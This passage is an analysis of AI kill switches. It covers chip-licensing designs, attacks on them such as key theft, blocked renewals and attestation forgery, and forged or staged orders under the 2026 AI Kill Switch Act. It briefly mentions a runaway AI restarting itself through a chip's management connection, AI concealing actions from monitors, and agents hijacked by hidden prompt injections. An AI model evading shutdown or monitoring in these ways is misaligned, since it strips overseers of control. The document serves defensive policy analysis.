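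That record is encouraging but limited. Britain has not fought a war with a state capable of such an attack since the meters came into use, and Viasat's modems also worked for years before anyone disabled them. The Dutch approach gives stronger protection, but it was possible only because grid companies could do without the function and still send an engineer to disconnect a household. Supporters of AI kill switches want them for emergencies in which sending an engineer might take too long.

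### Smartphone kill switches

California's smartphone law, Senate Bill 962, is the main counterexample because it required a shutdown function in an ordinary product that millions of people carried. The state adopted it in August 2014, and it applied to phones made from July 2015 and sold in California. An owner whose phone was stolen had to be able to make its main features unusable to anyone else, even if the thief reset it, and to reverse the lock later. Manufacturers could choose the technology, and owners could turn the function off in advance. A locked phone still had to be able to call emergency services.

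Opponents made much the same objection as Nvidia a decade later. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, warned that hackers could disable the phones of soldiers, officials and police officers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that the bill did not make clear who could activate the switch, and feared that criminals and the police would misuse it.

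The best-known figures on theft predate the law. Apple introduced its own version, Activation Lock, in September 2013. New York's attorney general and San Francisco's district attorney, who were campaigning for such locks, published a comparison in June 2014. In San Francisco, iPhone robberies fell 38% in the six months after Apple introduced the lock, while Samsung phone robberies rose 12%. In London, thefts of Apple devices fell 24% and those of Samsung phones rose 3%.

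The contrast between brands makes it unlikely that the fall was just part of a general decline in street crime. Some thieves may have switched to phones without a lock, so the comparison probably overstates how much total theft fell. The comparison also measures the effect of a feature that Apple added voluntarily. The law made such locks standard across manufacturers, and its separate effect on theft is much harder to establish.

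People have abused these locks, though on a small scale and mostly by getting into individual accounts. In May 2014, before the law took effect, owners of iPhones and iPads in Australia found their devices locked, with a message demanding money. The attackers had obtained the owners' Apple passwords and locked the devices with the function for finding a lost device. Apple said nobody had broken into its own systems. Owners who had set a passcode could unlock their devices without paying.

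Later, thieves instead found a way to stop owners from using the lock. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that some watched people enter their passcodes in bars, stole their iPhones, and used the passcodes to change the Apple account passwords, so the owners could no longer lock or locate their phones. In 2024 Apple added an optional protection that delays such changes by an hour when the phone is away from familiar places, which gives the owner time to lock it first.

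The feared mass shutdown of phones is not publicly known to have happened in the more than ten years since California's requirement took effect. This is good evidence that a law can require a shutdown function without causing a disaster. But the right to lock a phone belongs to its owner, and an attacker who steals one owner's password controls only that owner's devices. The operator of an AI service, or a government that could order it to shut down, would control everyone else's access. In that respect an AI kill switch is more like the Texas dealership's immobiliser, which someone with one employee's password could use against 1,100 customers.

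### Which functions did the law require?

None of the four harmful incidents involved a legally required shutdown function. The Texas dealership chose to install its immobilisers, Viasat and CrowdStrike used general channels for managing and updating equipment, and Cloudflare built its killswitch for its own convenience.

| Case | What stopped the service | Required by law? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
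| Texas cars, 2010 | Purpose-built remote immobiliser | No | Attack ended when the dealership reset its passwords |
| Viasat, 2022 | General management commands | No | Replacement of modems still under way after almost five weeks |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty file sent through an update channel | No | About 99% of sensors online after ten days |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Software error exposed by a kill switch | No | About 25 minutes |
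| British smart meters | No known mass disconnection | Yes, through the government's specification for meters | Not applicable |
| Smartphones in California | No known mass shutdown | Yes, for phones made from July 2015 | Not applicable |

This does not prove that mandated functions are safer. The table has only two of them, and China-linked hackers reached the interception systems that American law requires. The cases also can't show how often remote shutdown functions are abused, because functions that work without trouble are rarely reported on. Anderson and Fuloria noted that by 2010 Italy's largest utility had already installed more than 30 million smart meters, which let it remotely switch customers who did not pay to prepayment.

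The incidents suggest that a kill switch is only one of several ways to stop a service, and often not the easiest for an attacker to use. In each incident, the equipment accepted an instruction from a trusted source, and nothing limited how many customers the instruction could affect before someone noticed.

Recovery was quickest where the operator could still reach the equipment. Cloudflare's servers remained connected, so engineers could undo the mistake in minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file almost as quickly, but crashed computers could not simply download a fix. Many of Viasat's modems had lost the connection they needed to receive one. A shutdown command that stops AI work but leaves a chip's management connection running would therefore be much easier to reverse than one that turns off the whole machine. However, an attacker, or an AI system trying to restart itself, could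 also use that connection.

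## Can a shutdown mechanism in a chip be made hard to abuse?

A shutdown mechanism can be made hard to abuse, but only up to a point. Engineers could make a chip much harder to stop with a forged order than the cars in Texas, which anyone with an employee's password could disable. In the most detailed proposals, the chip works only while it holds a valid licence, and the authority stops it by withholding the next one, so there is no "off" order to forge. But an attacker can also stop the chip by blocking the delivery of licences, which doesn't require a key.

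### A remote disable command

In the simplest design, the chip switches itself off when it receives a signed order. A minimal version would work like this:

1. The authority writes an order containing the chip's ID and a serial number, and signs it with its private key.
2. The order travels over the internet to the server that houses the chip, which passes it on.
3. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has stored in its firmware or silicon. It also checks that the order names this chip and has a new serial number, so nobody can record an old order and send it again.
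4. If everything matches, the chip stops working until it receives a signed order to restart.

In this design, a chip needs no renewed authorization and keeps running unless it receives an "off" signal. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute rejects the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, arguing that the signal can't reliably reach a chip whose location is unknown if its holder has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet.

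This is also the design in which a stolen key would do the most harm to legitimate users. Each order names one chip, but a thief with the key and a list of chip IDs could sign a million orders within minutes. A daily limit built into the signing device, like the one Anderson and Fuloria proposed for smart meters, would not stop a thief who had copied the key and could sign orders elsewhere.

A geofenced chip would shut down without a signed order if its location check failed, so an attacker who could make the check fail could stop the chip without a key. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes geofencing firmware as a supplement to export controls and says it is unlikely to be perfectly secure.

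### An offline licence in the firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes an offline licence that a chipmaker could add through a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold. The licence works much like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. It is a small file containing a chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip uses it as follows:

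1. On starting up, the chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for an unused licence. The licence must name this chip, have a higher number than any the chip has used before, grant a plausible allowance and carry the regulator's signature.
3. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it has none, it refuses to compute until somebody supplies one.

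Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in about 7.7 days. Owners could automate most renewals, and could apply by email for a chip with no internet connection.

The regulator keeps the private key that signs licences. The matching public key is in the firmware, which the manufacturer signs to protect it from alteration. Petrie concedes that a chip owner who obtained the regulator's key could forge licences, and that someone with the manufacturer's private key could make altered firmware look legitimate. An employee of the manufacturer could also hide a backdoor in a genuine release.

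Petrie concedes that several other attacks are possible. Owners could save up licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing more. Someone with the right equipment could tamper with the meter or the part that halts the chip. Owners could also exploit a flaw in one firmware release indefinitely by never installing a later one. Petrie thinks physical attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That level of difficulty is a reasonable standard for stopping smugglers but a low one for stopping a hostile state.

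Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has the security features this design needs most. The amount of secure memory free for recording used licences is not public, but Petrie guesses that there may be room for only tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used one bit and 100 were free, a chip with a five-year life would need licences lasting about 18 days. The regulator could not then choose daily licences, even if the danger were urgent. Switching off the chip also forfeits the rest of the current licence, so every power cut would use up another one.

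### Thousands of security blocks in the silicon

The firmware licence is a single lock, and an attacker who gets past it has the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the lock through the silicon. Each of its "security blocks" needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Each block controls a small but essential piece of the chip, such as a circuit that adds numbers or directs data. A block works like this:

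1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero. It generates a random number, and the chip's owner forwards this number to the authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key hardwired into its circuit, then adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

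In the main version, the chip holds no secret that a thief could extract, because the private key stays with the authority. Petrie suggests mixing in blocks that use other kinds of cryptography, or none, so that a single mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the whole chip.

An attacker who wants to use a chip without permission has to get past many blocks, each without damaging the logic beside it. If each attempt independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance of getting past 1,000 blocks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Petrie observes that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

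A saboteur, however, needs to make only one of the thousands of blocks fail, because the chip's results are faulty if any block stops. The risk of accidental failure also grows with the number of blocks. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault in a year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks will fail every year. Petrie's security goals for the design include preventing the blocks from stopping legitimate work. He acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop it, but he expects ordinary chip-testing methods to keep that risk low.

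Some of his countermeasures would make sabotage easier. One is a detector that cancels a block's allowance if someone tries to confuse the circuit with a sudden change in voltage. A person who could disturb the power supply might be able to stop the chip. Blaze had the same worry about a Clipper chip that destroyed itself after too many false access fields.

Petrie and several colleagues have also proposed a single "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Ansari finds that one enclosed processor is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure, whereas the scattered blocks have redundancy but no protective boundary. The enclosure could respond to a break-in by blowing tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara,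 Kulp and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. With 100,000 chips and one false alarm per chip every thousand years, the fuses would destroy about 100 working chips a year.

### Attacks when there is no "off" message

A thief who steals the signing key for a disable command can stop other people's chips. In a licensing system, a stolen key instead lets the thief issue new licences and keep chips running that the authority wanted to stop. That would help smugglers and might help a runaway AI system, but it would not directly harm a hospital.

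Someone who wants to harm the hospital would try to interrupt the supply of licences instead. Cutting a data centre's network connection would block licences to one site, while flooding the servers that issue them could block licences to every site that depends on those servers. Every affected chip that fails closed would then stop once it had used up its allowance. Petrie suggests that chipmakers might distribute the licences from their existing servers, which would spare the regulator some work but make those servers a target.

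Destroying the authority's keys would be worse, because nobody could then sign another licence. *Embedded Off-Switches* acknowledges that this would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, so the authority has to balance the risk of losing its keys against the risk of theft.

An attacker could also trick the regulator into refusing to renew a chip's license. Petrie wants regulators to stop licensing chips that inspectors find missing. If a hacker altered an inspection report to list a hospital's chips as missing, the regulator might follow its own rules and stop the chips, even though all the cryptography worked correctly.

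The firmware design has no "off" message, but a thief with the regulator's key might still be able to disable a chip. The chip rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last one it used. If the thief got it to accept a licence with the highest possible number and a tiny allowance, the allowance would soon run out and the chip would reject every later licence as old. Engineers could prevent this by making the chip reject numbers that jump too far ahead. The security blocks avoid the problem because each licence is tied to a fresh random number.

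Even so, licences make sudden sabotage harder. A forged disable command could take effect within seconds, but someone who blocks renewals has to keep blocking them until the existing licences run out. Defenders can use that time to find another way to deliver the renewals.

### Grace periods and staggered expiry

Suppose a million chips have 30-day licences and renew them when ten days remain. If their renewal dates are spread evenly and an attacker blocks every renewal, no chips stop for the first ten days, and then 50,000 stop each day until day 30. If all the chips renew on the same day, an attacker who starts blocking renewals just before that day can stop all of them at once ten days later.

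Staggering the dates has little downside and gives the operator an early warning. When the first 50,000 chips stop, 95% are still working, and the operator can move the most important jobs to them. Licences measured in clock cycles would stagger somewhat without set dates, because busy chips use up their allowances sooner, but the busiest chips would then stop first, and they may be the ones people most need.

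Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that the authority has time to restore communications or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. This works only while the chips stay switched on, because the security blocks lose their allowance when the power goes off and accept only licences issued for a new random number. An attacker who cut both the power and the network could stop a data centre immediately and keep it from restarting until someone took the new numbers to the authority and brought back licences. The firmware design is less vulnerable to this attack, since a chip can store spare licences for a restart.

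The longer chips can run without a renewed licence, the longer a hospital can keep working through an outage, but a runaway AI system can also keep running for longer. In the example, an authority that refused all renewals would wait ten days for the first chip to stop and 30 for the last. With daily licences, every chip would stop within about a day, but an accidental outage of the licensing service would stop them just as quickly. The authority could issue long licences and add a disable command for emergencies, but then thieves would again have an "off" message to forge.

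A chip could slow down instead of stopping completely when its licence lapses. Ansari describes a proposal from the think tank RAND in which the chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed a hospital could not usefully run a large model, but it might be able to save its work, and the chip would stay connected for repairs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for slowing AI work by degrees, because a full stop disrupts every other job on the system and some threats don't require one. A partial slowdown also does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake.

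### Requiring several signatures

Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence, an approach called threshold authorisation. In a 3-of-5 system, the chip stores five public keys and accepts a message only if it carries signatures made with at least three of the matching private keys.

Suppose each key-holder independently has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, and an attacker needs at least three of the five keys. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the chances that four or all five are compromised brings the total to about 0.12%. With a single key, the risk would be 5%, so the 3-of-5 rule cuts it by a factor of more than 40.

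Requiring several holders to sign also means that a legitimate order fails if too many of them are unreachable. Suppose each holder is independently unreachable 10% of the time. An order that needs three of five signatures fails when three or more holders are unreachable, which happens about 0.9% of the time. If all five must sign, any one absence blocks the order, which happens 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the time.

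| Rule | Yearly chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that a valid order fails | Holders needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 1 |

The 3-of-5 rule protects against forgery better than a single key does and is more reliable in an emergency. The 5-of-5 rule protects almost completely against forgery but would be useless in an emergency.

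A failed disable command leaves a dangerous system running, whereas a failed licence renewal may leave legitimate users without their chips. Under a 5-of-5 licensing rule, any one holder could stop every chip by refusing to sign, and an attacker could do the same by taking one holder offline. A licensing authority might therefore prefer 2-of-5. Renewals would then fail only about 0.05% of the time, but the yearly chance of forged licences would rise to 2.3%. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems.

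All these figures hold only if the holders fail independently, which they may not. If all five use the same signing software, and there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker finds a flaw exposing every key, the chance of a forged message under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding more holders with the same software would hardly help. CrowdStrike's faulty file likewise crashed computers in many unrelated organisations at once.

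Using different software and signing devices would reduce this risk, though each additional product may have its own flaws. The holders should also use different internet providers, or one outage could make several unreachable. They should check the reasons for an order separately, because if all five rely on the same false report of a runaway model, three may sign in good faith.

The yearly figure also assumes that the holders notice thefts and replace their keys. If they notice nothing for five years, each key has about a 23% chance of having been stolen, and the chance that an attacker has at least three rises to 8%. A state could collect keys this way and save them for a war.

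*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes whoever holds the licence-signing key as the real governing authority, and says that the key holder's trustworthiness has to be assumed because the hardware cannot establish it. A chip can check that it has received three valid signatures, but it cannot verify that the three signers are independent.

### Recovering after a key theft

If a regulator's key is stolen and the chip stores the matching public key in firmware, the manufacturer can issue an update with a new public key. Roll-back protection should then prevent anyone from reinstalling the old firmware. This only works if whoever has the chip installs the update. A hospital threatened with forged disable commands will want to do so as soon as possible. A smuggler whose chips run on forged licences will refuse, and those chips will continue to accept the stolen key. If the thief also took the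 manufacturer's signing key, the update channel can no longer be trusted.

The security blocks offer no such remedy, because their public keys are part of the circuit. A saboteur can't change the keys, which was the most damaging step in Anderson and Fuloria's attack on smart meters, but the authority can't change them after a theft either. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only one batch. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the chips' designs, so that a flaw in one would not affect the rest, and note that owners replace AI chips every few years anyway.

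A threshold rule would still protect hardwired chips after the theft of one key, but less well. An attacker who has one of the five keys needs only two of the remaining four. With the same 5% yearly risk for each holder, the chance of losing control rises from 0.12% to 1.4% a year and stays there for the life of the chip.

### How secure are current AI chips?

Any of these designs would rely on security features like those already in Nvidia's chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examined the features of the H100 that support "confidential computing", a mode meant to keep a customer's data secret even from the company that runs the server. Only one of the chip's internal security processors can read the chip's secret key. Another checks Nvidia's signature on essential firmware before letting it start. The chip can also perform attestation, which means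 sending a signed report that it is genuine and running the expected software.

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to reconstruct much of this by intercepting messages between components, because Nvidia has published few specifications and keeps most of the relevant code closed. Nvidia's patents and one of its talks differ on which processor handles attestation. If outside experts struggle to find out how the existing locks work, they will also struggle to judge a kill switch that depends on those locks.

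The protections also do not cover availability. Gu and colleagues explain that confidential computing protects data from spying and alteration, but anyone who controls the host computer can deny service at will. An attacker with that much access can stop the chip's work without a kill switch. The security record of these chips is therefore much better evidence of how well they keep secrets and detect altered software than of how well they would prevent an unwanted shutdown.

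Newer hardware closes some of the gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its memory or its high-speed links to other GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a Blackwell GPU releases the keys for a confidential session only after the attestation checks succeed.

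But attestation has proved easier to cheat than many users assumed. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that reads memory traffic on recent Intel and AMD servers. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports, and could then sign false ones. They also passed Nvidia's check with a report from a different computer, while running the work itself without protection.

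The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the work extends to its newer server processors. Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to resist such attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these protections are supposed to guard against attackers with physical access.

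Schneier's objection is especially strong for chip licences, because the person with physical access may be the smuggler the licence is meant to control. Petrie's firmware design relies on attestation to prove that owners have installed the new firmware and are not hoarding licences. Chuang and colleagues' result shows that a regulator shouldn't trust a report just because it carries a valid signature. It does not show that Petrie's design would fail, because they did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip or bypass its firmware checks.

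Other research has found ways to disrupt GPUs from software by exploiting Rowhammer, a weakness in which repeated access to some memory cells changes the contents of neighbouring ones. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that in 2026 a University of Toronto team combined Rowhammer with flaws in Nvidia's drivers to take full control of the host computer. Another attack, GPUThor, affects some Nvidia cards even when the recommended error correction is on. On one workstation model, it forced a reset about every two hours, ending every running program, and within a day the card marked itself as needing replacement, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*.

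GPUThor can therefore cause an outage without any shutdown function. TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers found no such changes in the high-bandwidth memory that leading data-centre chips use, but that an older server chip, the A100, may still be at risk. None of these attacks targeted the processors that check signatures. They matter to a licensing system mainly because forced restarts waste licences, and because an intruder who controls the host computer can keep new licences from reaching the chip.

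### What engineers have built

Nobody has publicly shown a working version of any of these shutdown designs on an AI chip. In April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches and remote disablement as needing research and development, and rated controlling AI training with signatures from several parties lower, as "speculative". Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

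Many of the parts do exist. Chipmakers already use signed firmware and attestation, and engineers have built signature-checking circuits small enough for Petrie's security blocks. Intel has sold licences that unlock processor features through a service called Intel On Demand. This is a useful precedent for the licensing, but a customer trying to avoid a fee is a much weaker opponent than a state preparing for war. O'Gara and colleagues add that engineers have not extensively tested existing tamper protections on high-performance AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts and need cooling that a sealed enclosure could obstruct.

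Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept for the firmware licence would take three months and a sturdier version six. These were rough guesses, because the details of the chips are not public. The security blocks would require a new generation of hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep working outside any such system for years, so neither a saboteur nor a government could use it to stop them.

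Petrie also called for outside audits, attempts by independent researchers to break the design, and rewards for anyone who reported a flaw. He did not want to leave the testing to chipmakers, who might prioritize keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to customers. So far, outside researchers have had only his papers to examine, so they can find mistakes in the logic but not in the firmware or silicon.

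## Would the 2026 kill switch bills create a new target?

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a new target, the federal shutdown order, which a company must obey or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. A hacker could forge an order or trick officials into issuing one, and the bill does not say how a company should verify an order. Each company would keep and operate its own shutdown mechanism, so no single switch could stop every leading model, but the bill does not require companies to secure these mechanisms.

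### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The text on Lieu's House website is a draft dated ten days earlier, but news reports on the introduced bill describe the same thresholds, triggers and penalties.

The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates such a system, and offer the technology to others, for example as a hosted service. They must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Indian Express's *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as examples. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the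 bill's reach could grow without another vote in Congress.

Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary would have to make a rule requiring these companies to keep the ability to:

1. stop the model from running (the bill calls this stopping "inference");
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as risky;
4. shut the system down.

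Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists reducing a system's computing power and disabling individual capabilities among the required abilities, but the bill only directs the secretary to consider requiring such gradual measures.

The secretary, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could give an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The term covers four kinds of event. The first is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. In the third, an AI system conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and in the fourth, it pursues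 a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would carry out the order. Anadolu Agency notes that the department would get neither direct access to developers' servers nor a universal switch.

A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

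### Staged incidents and forged orders

An attacker could target the decision to order a shutdown by faking an incident. Only one of the four kinds of incident involves deaths or financial loss. Faking $100 million in damage would be difficult, but an intruder in a company's monitoring system could alter its logs to suggest that a model was hiding its actions.

The attacker might not need to fake anything. Many AI agents read web pages and emails as they work, and instructions hidden in them can sometimes hijack the agent. An agent hijacked this way at a power company would be pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the company intended. Read literally, the bill would treat this as a loss of control, which allows an emergency order. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a sensible official would suspend one account and leave the model running. But a series of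 hijackings at different companies could look like a fault in the model itself.

An order based on a staged incident would be genuine, so checking its signature would not expose the fraud. If the company petitioned at the end of its 48 hours and the secretary took the full five days, the model could be off for a week before the department answered. A company that could prove the deception immediately might persuade officials to lift the order within hours.

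A forged order would be easier to undo because there would be no real order to lift, but the company would first have to recognise the forgery. The bill doesn't specify what form an order takes, who delivers it or how the recipient should authenticate it. A careful company would call the department on a number it already had. The bill also requires a company to confirm to the secretary that it has carried out an order, which is an accidental safeguard. The confirmation would reveal a forgery, but only after the model was already off, and only if the company didn't send it to an address supplied by the forger.

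The bill requires the official who issues the order only to consult two other officials, so the company would receive one official's order and have no evidence that the other two knew about it. Requiring all three to sign could provide a better safeguard, because a forger would need three keys, as in the threshold schemes that Petrie suggests for chips.

The fine could discourage a company from taking time to check. The smallest company covered by the bill, with $500 million in annual revenue from its AI system, earns about $1.4 million a day from it, so one day's maximum fine would exceed two weeks of that revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine would be about 15% of one day's revenue. The pressure to obey before checking would therefore be greatest on the smaller companies, which may also have fewer security staff.

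Under the bill, the secretary could impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider good faith, so a company probably wouldn't be fined for taking half an hour to call the department. But an engineer who receives an order at three in the morning may know about the $20 million without knowing about these safeguards.

If someone bribed or threatened an official, the resulting order would pass every technical check. The two officials whom the secretary must consult might notice something wrong. The secretary would also have to report the incident to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. A petition for reconsideration would go back to the department that gave the order. The company might do best to ask the court to suspend the order, which the bill neither provides for nor rules out.

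Smaller requests may be easier to forge than an order for a full shutdown. An order to stop a leading model would be so unusual that a senior employee would probably call Washington to check it. But under the third required ability, the secretary could identify individual accounts as risky for something as minor as breaching the company's terms of service. The bill doesn't make clear whether the company must then suspend those accounts if there is no emergency order. If companies got used to receiving lists of suspicious accounts from the department, an attacker could send a forged list that included a hospital's account, and the company might suspend it without checking.

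### Who at the company could act alone?

The bill lets each company decide who can approve a shutdown. One company might require two senior engineers, while another might let whoever is on call do it. At the second company, a dishonest engineer or a thief with that engineer's credentials could stop the service without any federal order, much as the dismissed employee in Texas allegedly used a colleague's password to stop cars. Requiring two people would prevent this, but a company that wanted to obey orders quickly would have a reason to let one person act. Hosted services already need most of these functions, so the bill would add less risk here than by creating federal orders.

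The text does not require companies to protect the shutdown mechanism, log who uses it or test it. CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems within 180 days of enactment, and these could cover all three. But the binding rule is due within 90 days, so companies might have to build the mechanism three months before the standards came out.

The department could probably set up a secure procedure for its own orders without further legislation. Its power to make companies secure their mechanisms is less clear, because the bill's list of what the rule must require does not include security. Lawyers for the department could argue that a company has not "maintained" the ability to shut down a model if a hacker can disable that ability. This argument would help against blocked shutdowns but do little about malicious triggering, because a mechanism still works even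 if an unauthorized person can trigger it.

CISA may well write better security rules than the bill requires, but Salt Typhoon's access to wiretap systems is a reason not to rely on that.

The bill also does little to ensure anyone checks that the switch works. The department must verify a shutdown, by audit or inspection for example, but only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. Officials could investigate earlier but would not have to. A company that discovered a technical defect would have 30 days to correct it before it counted as a violation. This grace period gives companies a reason to look for faults and fix them, but it could also leave a known fault in place for a month without penalty.

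The reporting rules also have a gap. A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Sabotage of a legitimate shutdown is covered, but a fraudulent shutdown does not clearly fit any of the four definitions of a covered incident. If a hacker stopped a model with stolen credentials, this bill might not require the company to tell the department, although other laws might. CISA could then miss the chance to warn other companies. Adding unauthorised use of the shutdown mechanism to the list of covered incidents would close the gap.

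Under the bill, federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit, so an attacker could not use those laws to get a description of a company's mechanism. But the department would collect such information from all the largest developers, which would make its files a target, as wiretap records were for Salt Typhoon.

### What would happen to services that depend on the model?

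TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. Many companies sell products built on another company's model, so one shutdown order could stop services whose users have never heard of the model's developer.

The bill requires the secretary, when writing the rule, to consider both moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version and the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This duty does not apply to emergency orders, which need only be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill does not expressly require the secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would do before giving an order.

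If the secretary ordered a developer to withdraw its newest model and the developer moved customers to the previous one, the hospital that uses a hosted model to check prescriptions might notice little difference. But if a saboteur stopped the developer's whole service, the hospital would lose access to the previous model too, and the bill does not require hospitals to have any other fallback.

The developer would have to notify users of an order as soon as practicable, but not necessarily before it took effect. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The developer could then restart the saved model in far less time than it would take to train a new one.

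Losing a model during a cyberattack could be especially damaging. After OpenAI's experimental models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the platform's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Delangue was not discussing kill switches, but if defenders come to rely on one company's model, an attacker could use its kill switch to shut it down just before attacking something else.

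### Proposals in the Senate, California and Britain

The AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but the developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. An attacker would therefore have no federal order to forge. Stolen company credentials would still be as dangerous as under the House bill, and officials would have no power to overrule a company that refused to act.

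On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

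The House bill's thresholds largely answer Paul's question, since few makers of prescription software earn $500 million a year from it. Most doctors would not have to pay to build a switch, but any software they use that is built on a large developer's model would still stop if the developer's switch shut that model down.

California has not yet chosen a design. In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom set up an expert panel to write an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to have one. The panel could still recommend protections that the House bill lacks, such as approval by two people, regular tests and a secure way to deliver orders.

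British proposals have concentrated on data centres. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes an MP's amendment meant to deal with AI that escapes human control. It also explains that existing law might not be enough, because Britain's Export Control Act 2002 could cover AI but is mainly meant to stop high-risk technology from leaving the country.

Putting the switch at a data centre changes who controls it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that the organisation able to shut down an AI may be neither its developer nor its owner. A data-centre operator might have trouble telling which machines were running a dangerous model, and so shut down the whole building. A forged order to the operator could therefore do more local damage than an order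 to a developer that affected a single model.

The government rejected the amendment. In September members of the House of Lords also called for a kill switch, and *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the government had rejected such calls. The headline quotes the objection that superintelligences created in the United States would "steamroll" people in Britain anyway. A British order could close a data centre in Britain but not one in Virginia. An attacker would face the same limit and could not use a British switch to stop a model that British hospitals were using on American servers.

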